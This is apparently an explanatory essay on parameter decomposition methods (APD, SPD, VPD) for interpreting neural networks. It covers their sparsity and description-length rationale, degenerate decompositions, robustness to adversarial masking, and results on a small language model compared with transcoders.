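$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r \in [0,1]} D\Big( f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\; f\big(x\,\big|\textstyle\sum_c \big(g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c\big) P_c\big) \Big).$$

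Random masks rarely include rare, harmful combinations, such as the worst choice in the earlier example of a thousand tiny effects that cancel. VPD searches for them by gradient ascent on $r$, adjusting the masks step by step to increase the error, while the rest of training minimizes it. This search can find harmful masks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst ones. Because it cannot mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1, it tends to push importances up, against the penalty that pushes them down.

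VPD also predicts the importances differently from SPD. Each of SPD's small networks takes one number as input, which is how strongly its subcomponent responds. That number is enough for the second matrix of the pentagon when one feature is present, because only the correct piece can respond more strongly than 0.447. In a language model, whether a response matters can depend on later layers and other words. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a single transformer that takes the activations of all layers at all positions and predicts every importance at once.

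The last two terms of VPD's loss discourage subcomponents that are important on many inputs and keep the remainder small. The remainder is what is left of each weight matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to the original weights. VPD treats the remainder as an extra component with a fixed importance of zero, so the network has to work whether or not the remainder is present.

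### Few active components make a short description

Braun and colleagues justify the preference for few active components with the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. They ask how many bits it takes to state which components mattered on one input and how much each of them mattered.

One way is to write down a value for every component. With $C$ components and $\alpha$ bits for each value, this costs $C\alpha$ bits. The other way is to list only the active components. Each entry then needs $\log_2 C$ bits to identify the component, plus $\alpha$ bits for its value, so $L_0$ active components cost

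$$L_0\,(\alpha + \log_2 C)$$

bits. The VPD decomposition of a language model had 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were active at each position in the text. At 8 bits per value (an arbitrary but reasonable precision), a full list costs about 79,800 bits. Identifying one subcomponent takes 13.3 bits, so the short list costs $205 \times 21.3$, or about 4,400 bits, roughly an eighteenth as much.

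The saving is large, but the sparse list would be shorter than the full one even with 3,700 active subcomponents, so saving space does not require that only a few be active. The list does get shorter as fewer subcomponents are active, and under the principle, the shortest list is best.

The formula also determines how much the total number of components counts relative to the number that are active. Doubling the total to about 20,000 adds one bit to each entry in the list, or 205 bits in all. Ten more active components would add slightly more than that. The formula does not count the bits needed to describe the components themselves, so a large collection of rarely used components adds very little. Anyone who thinks, as in the operating-system objection, that understanding depends on a manageable total would want the formula to penalize a large total more heavily. The requirement that the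 components sum to the original weights limits how many useful components there can be, but it does not increase the penalty for a large total.

The same accounting tells us when to merge pieces. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together need two identifying numbers as separate components, but only one as a single rank-two component, which saves 13.3 bits each time. If they are not always active together, merging wastes bits on inputs that need only one of them. For two equally common pieces, let $q$ be the share of one piece's active inputs on which the other is active as well. Merging shortens the description if

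$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C},$$

which is about 55% with the numbers above. At 32 bits per value, the threshold rises to 83%. If values cost nothing, it falls to zero, everything merges, and the decomposition returns the original network as one component. The precision $\alpha$ thus determines how finely the method divides a network, and nothing in the network itself says what it should be.

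Description length gives some support to the fifth step. If a network consists of mechanisms it seldom uses, then listing the active ones is a short way to describe each input, and an unrelated split is unlikely to give a shorter description. This is a reason to expect the right answer, but it isn't a proof. Bushnaq and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, the bits measure the wrong thing. Researchers want a short account of the computation, and a short list of the parameters it uses is only a proxy for that. Two subcomponents of the same rank take the same number of bits to describe, even if one interacts with later neurons in a much more complicated way.

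### When a mechanism is always on

As in the earlier network with two separate halves, removal tests have little to go on when a mechanism is active on every input. Such a mechanism is therefore a good test of what happens when the assumption fails. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* created such a case by inserting an identity matrix $I$ into the pentagon model:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

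The identity matrix $I$ passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged, whichever feature is present. The researchers allowed SPD up to 20 subcomponents in each matrix. It used five for $W$ (one per feature) and two for $I$, and the rest shrank to almost zero. In a larger model, with 40 features in ten dimensions, it used 40 for $W$ and ten for $I$. APD could not find the correct components in these models.

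So SPD did not invent a separate identity mechanism for each feature. It used as many pieces as the matrix's rank requires, and kept them active. Because they are active together, a later grouping step can join them into one component. The individual pieces have little meaning by themselves, since there are many ways to choose them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

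The rule does not rank them quite equally, though. If the two pieces write along the directions of two of the features, each of those features needs only one piece, and the average number of pieces needed for a single feature falls from 2 to 1.6. The search for removable parts can therefore impose a pattern from the data on a mechanism that treats all features alike.

It also matters how strictly the method tests removal. Consider a false split of the identity with one piece for each feature, which reads and writes that feature's direction $u_i$ (scaled to length 1). These five pieces add up to two and a half times the identity:

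$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_i u_i^\top = 2.5\, I.$$

A filler component equal to $-1.5\,I$ makes the total correct. The network works perfectly if we keep only the piece for the feature that is present. On single features, the false split needs one active component, while the true split usually needs two rank-one pieces. A rule that tested only joint removal would therefore select the false split.

Testing partial combinations exposes the trick. If we leave in the piece for a neighbouring feature, the network's output for that feature is 0.447 although the feature is absent. If we leave in the filler, the hidden vector changes sign and the network fails to detect the feature that is present. Braun and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network. They take any set of specialist networks that can do its tasks and add one component to make up the difference from the real weights. The fifth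 step of the argument is therefore implausible without the any-combination test.

The toy model of compressed computation, in which 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, turned out to have an always-on mechanism that was not planned. APD split the matrices into and out of the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split the first matrix the same way, but split the second into 50 subcomponents, many of which were active whichever function was in use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets these 50 as a single mechanism of rank 50 that carries the neurons' outputs onward, and attributes APD's different result to a poor choice of $k$.

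This interpretation is probably right, but nobody knew the correct answer beforehand. The researchers had considered both possibilities and preferred SPD's decomposition because its components reproduced the network's computations more cleanly and fitted theoretical predictions better. A split by function would have used fewer active components. An average input contained one feature, so that split would need about one active piece of the second matrix, while SPD's decomposition needs up to 50. SPD didn't produce the sparser split only because it requires the output to be preserved under random ablations.

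When the researchers made the penalty on importances too strong, SPD started to divide the second matrix by function. The importances of the main subcomponents fell far below 1, many subcomponents had small importances for other functions, and the masked network reproduced the original less accurately. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of the first matrix were active for each function. The intermediate setting gave 100 subcomponents for the first matrix and 50 for the second. A method built on the assumption can therefore identify a mechanism that is always active, but it can also split one up if it favors sparsity too strongly.

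In a toy model, a researcher can adjust the penalty until the method finds the known mechanisms. For language models, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests adding a known mechanism. For example, a researcher could insert an identity matrix at some layer and check that the method returns it as one high-rank component. This test would detect a penalty strong enough to split the identity matrix into several components. It would reveal less about always-on mechanisms that do something more complicated, or that share their directions with thousands of rarer ones.

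## Why few active components need not be the right components

A network's weights can be split into components so that exactly one is active on every input, even though the split is unrelated to how the network works. Such splits are easy to construct, and ruling them out requires criteria in addition to sparsity.

### Wrong splits with one active component

The simplest wrong split treats the whole network as one component. The components then add up to the original weights, exactly one is active on every input, and there is nothing to remove in the any-combination test. Only a demand for simplicity, such as APD's penalty on rank or VPD's restriction to rank-one pieces, excludes this solution. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 24 matrices of rank at most 768, so as a single component it could have a total rank of 18,432. Their decomposition uses an average of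 205 rank-one pieces at each text position. Counting active components therefore favors the undivided network by a factor of 205, while counting their total rank favors the decomposition by a factor of up to about 90.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a wrong split made of simple parts. For every data point $x$, invent a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$ by itself:

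$$f(x\,|\,\theta_x) = f(x\,|\,\theta^*).$$

A network's parameters $\theta^*$ can be split so that each data point $x$ has its own component $\theta_x$, with an importance of 1 on that point and 0 on all others. A filler component, $\theta^* - \sum_x \theta_x$, has an importance of 0 everywhere and makes the components sum to $\theta^*$. This split is a lookup table of the training data, and building it requires the network's outputs but no knowledge of its internal workings.

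Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 1. With 1,000 data points, the split has one invented component of weight 1 for each data point and a filler of weight −999. The weights sum to 1, every component has rank one, and each input needs only one component. The split passes the joint removal test perfectly, because removing all the inactive components together leaves a multiplier of 1. But it fails the any-combination test. Removing only the filler makes the network multiply by 1,000, and leaving every inactive component at a random strength between 0 and 1 makes the multiplier wrong by about 250 on average.

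Testing on new text would also expose a lookup table, because it has no component for that text. This test would not expose the specialist networks that Braun and colleagues describe, where a filler again makes up the difference from the real weights. A specialist that translates Greek can translate new Greek sentences, so its outputs could be right on all held-out data even if its weights have nothing in common with how the original network translates. The requirement that components be removable in any combination excludes this split too, because each specialist has to keep working while parts of the filler and of the other specialists are present.

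A milder error is to split a real mechanism into too many subcomponents. Suppose a mechanism acts on a two-dimensional space and should have two subcomponents, but we divide it into 100, each aligned with the activations on a few training inputs. If the 100 directions are evenly spread, the subcomponents at full strength add up to 50 times the correct map, just as the five pieces of the identity matrix added up to 2.5 times the identity. Leaving in some of the unneeded subcomponents makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that VPD should avoid feature splitting, the tendency of dictionary methods to replace one broad feature with many narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

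### Several circuits in one rank-one piece

Removal tests cannot separate circuits that fit into the same rank-one piece. Suppose circuit A reads direction $v_A$, circuit B reads direction $v_B$, and both write $u$. Then

$$u v_A^\top + u v_B^\top = u\,(v_A + v_B)^\top,$$

which still has rank one. If the two circuits never run on the same input, one piece is active at a time whether we merge them or not. The merged version is as sparse as the separate one, adds up just as well, and passes the same removal tests.

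Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so the matrices in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into the eight merged matrices has an average of one active component, the same as a decomposition into the 64 separate circuits. The researchers also saw signs of merging in trained decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and another when they pointed the opposite way.

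VPD's remedy is an additional penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a piece is active. If we treat importances as 0 or 1, a piece that is active at $n$ positions in a batch adds

$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

to the penalty. VPD trained on batches of 32,768 positions. In a batch of that size, each merged piece of the ping pong network would be active at 4,096 positions and cost 12 per activation, while each separate piece would be active at 512 positions and cost 9. VPD gives this term half the weight of the ordinary penalty, which is 1 per activation in both cases. Separating the circuits therefore lowers the combined cost from 7 to 5.5 per activation.

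The logarithm has a justification in terms of description length. Suppose we store each number in a piece with $b$ bits, so that the rounding error $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $2^{-b}$. If this error raises the divergence by about $a\delta^k$ wherever the piece is active, the total over $n$ positions is $n a \delta^k$. To keep that total below a fixed limit, we need

$$b \geq \frac{1}{k}\log_2 n + \text{const}.$$

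A piece that is active twice as often needs $1/k$ more bits per number. The number of bits needed to describe the active pieces on every input then includes a term that grows like $n \log_2 n$. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form mainly because it worked in practice, and that they are not confident it is the best.

The obvious worry is that the same penalty could divide a general mechanism by context. Suppose a mechanism reads a direction $p$ that stands for plural nouns, and that the activations also contain a direction $e$ for English prose or $c$ for computer code, all at right angles and of length 1. We could try to split the mechanism into two pieces that read

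$$v_1 = \tfrac12(p + e - c), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac12(p - e + c).$$

These add up to $p$. On a plural noun in English, $p + e$, the first piece responds with 1 and the second with 0, and in code the responses are reversed. On plurals alone, the split looks perfect and has a lower frequency penalty. But on an English word that is not a plural noun, the original mechanism responds with 0 while the pieces respond with ½ and −½. They cancel only if both are present, so both count as active unless later layers are unaffected by responses of that size. English words that are not plural nouns are common, so the split would usually raise the total penalty.

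General mechanisms therefore have some protection if the data contain each context without the feature. The protection disappears if plurals in English and plurals in code produce activations at right angles to each other, because the mechanism then has no shared direction to read. In that case the equation for merging circuits A and B applies exactly, and the frequency penalty favours two pieces, even though whether the network has one mechanism for plurals or two that write the same thing seems to be a question of definition.

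### Adding up explanations of single inputs

The any-combination test also makes it possible to add up explanations of single inputs, for any number of inputs and not just the two considered earlier. Let $S(x)$ be the set of components that are active on $x$. If the test holds, then for any set $T$ of other components,

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\sum_{c \in S(x) \cup T} P_c\Big) \approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*).$$

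The set $T$ can contain everything needed for a million other inputs. We can therefore collect the active components for every prompt that involves, say, closing a bracket, and the network built from all of them will work on each of those prompts. The error does not build up as we add prompts, because the test covers each larger set directly. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to extend this approach from single inputs to narrow behaviours, and eventually to the whole model.

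The lookup table lacks this property. Each component explains its own data point, but the components don't work together. In the one-weight example, a network with the components for two data points multiplies by 2, which gives the wrong output for both.

The formula guarantees a correct combined explanation, but not a short one. At each position, 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents are active. If they were selected at random, about 34 positions would be enough to involve half of all subcomponents. Real text reuses subcomponents much more than random selection would, since neighbouring words share a topic and a grammar, but the combined list for a broad class of inputs may still be long.

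### A test for splitting

To find out whether VPD invents narrow subcomponents when it has room for them, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the capacity of their main run, or from about 19,500 to 156,000 subcomponents. They counted those that fired at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four capacities, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. (The figure of 9,972 for the main run comes from a different criterion, a threshold on average causal importance.)

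They compared this with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer of sparsely active units, called latents, trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Nearly all latents were in use both in a transcoder with about 4,000 of them and in one with about 32,000, so the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The flat count is good evidence that VPD doesn't divide mechanisms without limit. The frequency penalty strengthens this evidence, because replacing one common subcomponent with two rarer ones would have lowered that penalty if the replacements had passed the removal tests. A flat count could also mean that training fails to use spare subcomponents. That seems less likely, since Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms.

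Bushnaq and colleagues also found a flaw in SPD that explains much of why it split the always-on matrix in the model of compressed computation. SPD's masks could fall slightly below zero, which subtracted a little of a subcomponent instead of just removing it. When they prevented negative masks, the splitting largely disappeared. Demanding too much sparsity may therefore be less harmful than the original experiment suggested, at least in that model.

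A second comparison used the directions that latents and subcomponents write. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger transcoder had split them. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

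The second comparison is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because different VPD runs don't produce very similar subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.52 for the directions they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81. If the best match for a typical subcomponent is around 0.5, many subcomponents have no match above the threshold, let alone two.

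Some disagreement between runs is harmless, because two runs can find the same component, such as an identity matrix, and divide it into different rank-one pieces. This is probably not the main cause, since grouping the pieces into components raised agreement only from 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices to 0.32 for components, though the researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully.

They suggest that a network may have "an entire space" of equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. Training on the model's final output, as VPD does, may also cause some of the disagreement, since transcoders trained that way agreed no better across seeds (0.44 for per-layer transcoders and 0.35 for ones that span layers). Two runs can therefore meet all the demands about equally well and still return noticeably different subcomponents, so a low number of active subcomponents can't identify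 one decomposition as the right one, even combined with the other demands.

### How much robustness to demand

These arguments assume that a decomposition passes the any-combination test. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how close their decomposition comes to passing by running an adversarial search for harmful removals on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens and measuring the divergence from the original output. The last column of the table converts this divergence into the geometric mean factor by which the probabilities of the original model's predictions fall.

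| Search steps | Divergence | Probabilities fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | $9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277$, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, removing the supposedly unneeded pieces therefore leaves a model that does far worse than this, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

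Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial search to VPD because a search could find worse-than-random results in decompositions trained only on random removals. VPD withstands a short search, but a longer one finds the same kind of failure. During training, the search takes only three steps per batch, although its masks carry over from one batch to the next.

The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible removal, because the worst ones can stop the noise from idle circuits from cancelling, as in the earlier example of a thousand tiny effects. If an exactly correct decomposition had roughly 9,800 idle subcomponents of equal effect and random sign, the worst removal on one input would still disturb the output about a hundred times as much as a typical random removal ($\sqrt{9{,}800} \approx 99$).

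They distinguish such noise from systematic flaws by considering how people use a decomposition. Suppose we remove the subcomponents that are active only in biology texts to erase a model's knowledge of biology. This removal is very unlikely to match the pattern of noise on some unrelated sentence, and if it did, it would damage the model's output only on that sentence. A systematic flaw could damage the model on many unrelated inputs. For this reason, the search in the table had to keep each subcomponent's removal strength the same across the whole batch.

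This is a good argument against demanding full robustness, but it accounts for little of the failure in the table, because the search was already restricted in the way that is supposed to stop it from exploiting noise. It adjusted about 39,000 strengths to increase the average divergence over a batch of 65,536 text positions, and a removal that deletes negative noise at one position will often delete positive noise at another. The search could still have tuned the strengths to that batch to some extent, especially if the noise is similar at neighbouring positions. Applying the same masks to fresh text would show how much of the damage is systematic.

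Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that much better results are achievable. Their practical standard is robustness to the removals someone would realistically make. This is sensible when a person removes a topic by hand, but less reassuring when an algorithm chooses the removals, because an algorithm that looks for a small set of subcomponents with the right output can end up exploiting flaws. The researchers use such an algorithm to find the subcomponents behind a single prediction, and they apply random or adversarial masks during the search as a safeguard.

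To add up explanations of different inputs, the decomposition needs to be robust to a narrower class of removals, those that keep the components one input needs along with the components certain other inputs need. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the search at these combinations. The existing figures don't show whether these combinations are among the harmful ones, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be added up.

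### Few per input or few in total

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, Filan asked why APD minimises the number of components active on each input and not the total number of components. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input has only three active components, but someone trying to understand the network has to study all six.

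Sharkey replied that the total should also be small, and that training achieves this indirectly because each update averages over a batch, which favours components that several inputs can share. Filan was not convinced, because APD trains only the top components for each input, and he could not see what would push components 1, 3 and 5 towards 2, 4 and 6. Sharkey then described two components that respond to the same feature. One will usually have a slightly higher attribution, so APD selects it, training strengthens it, and it gradually takes over the feature.

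In Filan's version of the idea, if two inputs really use the same machinery in the network, training pushes both sets of components towards it, and the sets merge. Sharkey broadly agreed, but Filan pointed out that this explanation assumes the network has a definite set of mechanisms to find. Sharkey said he was undecided about that. He suggested that even for a hand-designed network, the designer's account might be the best one only because equivalent accounts use more parts or more complicated ones.

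The requirement that the components add up to the weights discourages duplicates more directly, even without a penalty on the total. Suppose components 1 and 2 are full copies of one mechanism, used on different inputs. Together they contribute the mechanism twice, so another component would have to subtract one copy, which the any-combination test rules out. Two half-strength copies would add up correctly, but every input that uses the mechanism would then need two active components instead of one.

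Minimising the total number of pieces would also give the wrong result in the pentagon example. Splitting by rows gives two pieces and splitting by columns gives five, so this rule would select the rows and miss the five mechanisms. More generally, the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to a matrix is its rank, whatever the data, so the total alone contains no information about how the network uses the matrix.

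In the language model, the aims of having few active components per input and few components in total conflict less than one might expect. Reproducing the model's 24 matrices exactly could take as many as 18,432 rank-one pieces, while VPD's decomposition has 9,972 alive subcomponents. That is still a lot of parts to study. Sparsity per input makes a single prediction easier to explain, but it does little to answer the objection that understanding the whole system depends on how many parts there are to learn.

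### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

Parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, with each part able to do its job without the others. One participant in the forum debate questioned this with a matrix that multiplies everything by five:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the network represents three features in these two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

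$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 0.866 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ -0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It seems natural to give each feature its own piece, $5\,v_i v_i^\top$, which multiplies that feature's direction by five. But the three pieces add up to too much:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -2.17 \\ -2.17 & 3.75 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 2.17 \\ 2.17 & 3.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 7.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

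Shrinking each piece to two thirds of its size corrects the sum, but then no piece alone gives the full output for its own feature. On $v_1$, the first piece gives 3.33 instead of 5, and the other two have to supply the remaining 1.67, so all three would be active whenever any feature is present.

The participant concluded that $M$ should stay whole, which is also what APD's principles imply. Treating it as one component takes far fewer numbers than listing a piece for every feature, especially if the plane contains many feature directions. And no change to the matrix would stop it from acting on one of the three features without also changing how it acts on the other two. The example shows that a network can have more features than mechanisms and that the weights may not contain a separate piece for each feature, so it is not a counterexample to additivity.

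The more serious doubt concerns nonlinear neurons. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, its response to any of them depends on the rest. Removing one input changes the level the others must reach before the neuron fires. Each function would therefore keep working without the others only if the weights were rather special.

However, the theoretical constructions for computation in superposition do have weights of this special kind. Each circuit's weights add to those of the others, and the neurons tolerate the small disturbances that result. The same participant acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which was that no trained network was known to work that way. In the toy model of superposition and in a hand-coded network from the APD paper, each weight belongs to only one component, so additivity holds trivially. The network trained on the fourth power of the error looks like a better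 test of additivity because each of its neurons serves several functions.

A weaker assumption than additivity is that for every set of mechanisms, some weights implement exactly that set, even if we can't get them by adding up fixed parts. For example, suppose mechanisms A and B share a neuron, and both need its bias to be −0.5 to filter out noise. The full network, a network with only A, and a network with only B all need a bias of −0.5. But adding the weights of the two smaller networks would give a bias of −1.

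We can restore additivity here by making the bias a third component that is active whenever A or B is. Braun and colleagues do something similar in APD, where all the biases together form a component that is active on every input. A parameter decomposition can therefore still work when mechanisms share machinery, but the sharing adds to the number of active components. If a network's mechanisms share a lot of machinery, the components that add up correctly may be less sparse than the mechanisms a person would list.

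In VPD, the remainder makes the sum correct for any set of subcomponents, so checking the sum cannot detect a failure of additivity. A failure would have to show up as too many active subcomponents or as damage from removals that should be harmless. The damage in the longer searches could be a sign of such a failure, but it could just as well come from imperfect training.

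## What decomposed language models show

Researchers can use VPD to count how many pieces a language model needs at each position in a text, at least for one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained this model on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text and code. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are outside the word embeddings. The decomposition started with 38,912 pieces, called subcomponents, or 9,728 for each of the model's four blocks (an attention layer and an MLP). After training, 9,972 of them were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At each position, an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had a causal importance above zero.

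| Block | Alive subcomponents | Active per position | Share of those alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

This averages fewer than nine active rank-one pieces for each of the 24 matrices, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The first block has the most alive subcomponents but uses the smallest share of them at a time, presumably because it deals mostly with individual words and many of its subcomponents respond to only a few words. Taken at face value, these counts match what the strong form of the sparse-mechanism assumption predicts.

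### What the subcomponents respond to

Many subcomponents have recognisable functions. In the second block's attention layer, one is active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another on newlines and the ends of texts. Another is active on brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common connecting words, and it matters on 16% of tokens. In the third block's MLP, six subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere.

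Two subcomponents in the second block's attention layer are active almost all the time, one on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. They help the model to attend to recent words. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position $t$ with a key vector from an earlier position $t'$, and VPD splits the resulting score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents:

$$Z_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot \varphi_t)\,\big(u_c^\top R_{t-t'}\,u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot \varphi_{t'}).$$

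Here $c$ runs over the subcomponents of the query matrix and $c'$ over those of the key matrix. The outer factors measure how strongly each responds to the text. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance between the positions, which the model encodes with the rotation $R$. For the two constantly active subcomponents, the middle factor is largest at short distances, so the model attends to recent words regardless of what they are. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent of this pair, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made little difference on average.

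The same query subcomponent also pairs with the key subcomponent for punctuation, most strongly at longer distances. This pair lets the model attend to the last comma or bracket, which presumably helps it close brackets and continue lists. The mechanism runs only when there is punctuation to find, but its query subcomponent is almost always active. Counting active subcomponents can therefore overstate how many mechanisms are constantly in use.

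Another query subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without mattering for the output. It responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs, such as "seem" and "remain", but it is usually causally important only after "it", "there" or "here". It therefore matters in "there is a problem" but not in "he was excited". This is because a query subcomponent affects the output mainly through attention, and this one needs a matching key earlier in the text. The matching is not very precise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

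To test how coherent the subcomponents are in general, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one text in a set on which a subcomponent was inactive. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When they ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of standard transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLPs. This is useful evidence because nothing in VPD's loss rewards a subcomponent for making sense to a reader. It doesn't settle whether the subcomponents are the network's own mechanisms, since transcoder latents pass the same test.

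### What the sparse version loses

If the inactive subcomponents do nothing, the model should predict text equally well without them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this using the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. All the decomposed versions below omit the remainder, the small part of each matrix that the subcomponents do not cover.

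| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only causal importances above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only causal importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only causal importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training it took to reach a given loss. The sparse version has a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after 11.8% of its training, or about 11,800 of 100,000 steps. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end, so the measure exaggerates small differences between good models. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 reduces the compute recovered by 18%.

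The original model gives the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 1 in 15, and the sparse version gives it about 1 in 19. This is a moderate loss for a model that uses about 2% of its alive subcomponents at a time. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

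The model with all its subcomponents is nearly as good as the original, so almost all of the damage comes from removing subcomponents that VPD had classed as inactive. There are roughly 9,800 of these at each position, and together they raise the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter.

One explanation is that the language model relies on many small contributions that add up, which would count against the strong form of the assumption. Alternatively, the network that predicts causal importance may miss some subcomponents that matter, or training may not have separated the mechanisms cleanly. In the table, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, so the subcomponents with the lowest nonzero importances contribute little. If the importances are accurate, those just below the threshold should each contribute even less, and the damage would have to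 come from very many of them together. But it could equally come from a few subcomponents with badly wrong importances.

The remaining loss also depends on how the decomposition is trained. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could make the sparse version almost perfect by including its error in the training loss. They left it out because the decomposition could then fit the outputs without capturing more of what the original network computes. A higher loss therefore doesn't refute the assumption, nor would lowering it this way confirm it.

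### Why the count is weak evidence of sparsity

The figure of 205 has a similar weakness, because the method that produced it penalises activity. Bushnaq and colleagues say the strength of this penalty is one of the settings that usually need the most adjustment, so 205 partly reflects how much loss they were willing to accept.

It would be more informative to report the full curve of loss against the number of active subcomponents, along with the same curve for a network that has no sparse mechanisms to find. Li and colleagues found that few neurons fire even in networks trained on random labels, so a low count might not come from meaningful specialisation.

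The constantly active subcomponents are better evidence than the average, because VPD kept them despite the penalty. Including the part for frequent use, the penalty per activation is about 8.5 units for a subcomponent active at every position in a training batch and about 3.5 for one active at a thousandth of the positions. If VPD could make anything look sparse, it should have broken up the two subcomponents that track recent words. It didn't, which suggests that subcomponents elsewhere are rarely active because of the network as well as the penalty.

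### Comparison with transcoders

Other methods can also describe a model with few active parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. Standard transcoders increased the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts. This held for counts of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP and total active parameters.

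But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the transcoders, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while a standard transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' own outputs. VPD no longer did better when Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too. When each transcoder received the original model's activations as input, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents per MLP increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

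These better transcoders worked well only under the conditions of their training, in which each one received activations from the original model's unaltered earlier layers. When researchers replace several MLPs, the later replacements can receive activations that contain errors from the earlier ones. A faithful replacement should work about equally well in both cases.

| Method | Loss increase with original activations | Loss increase with altered activations |
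|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

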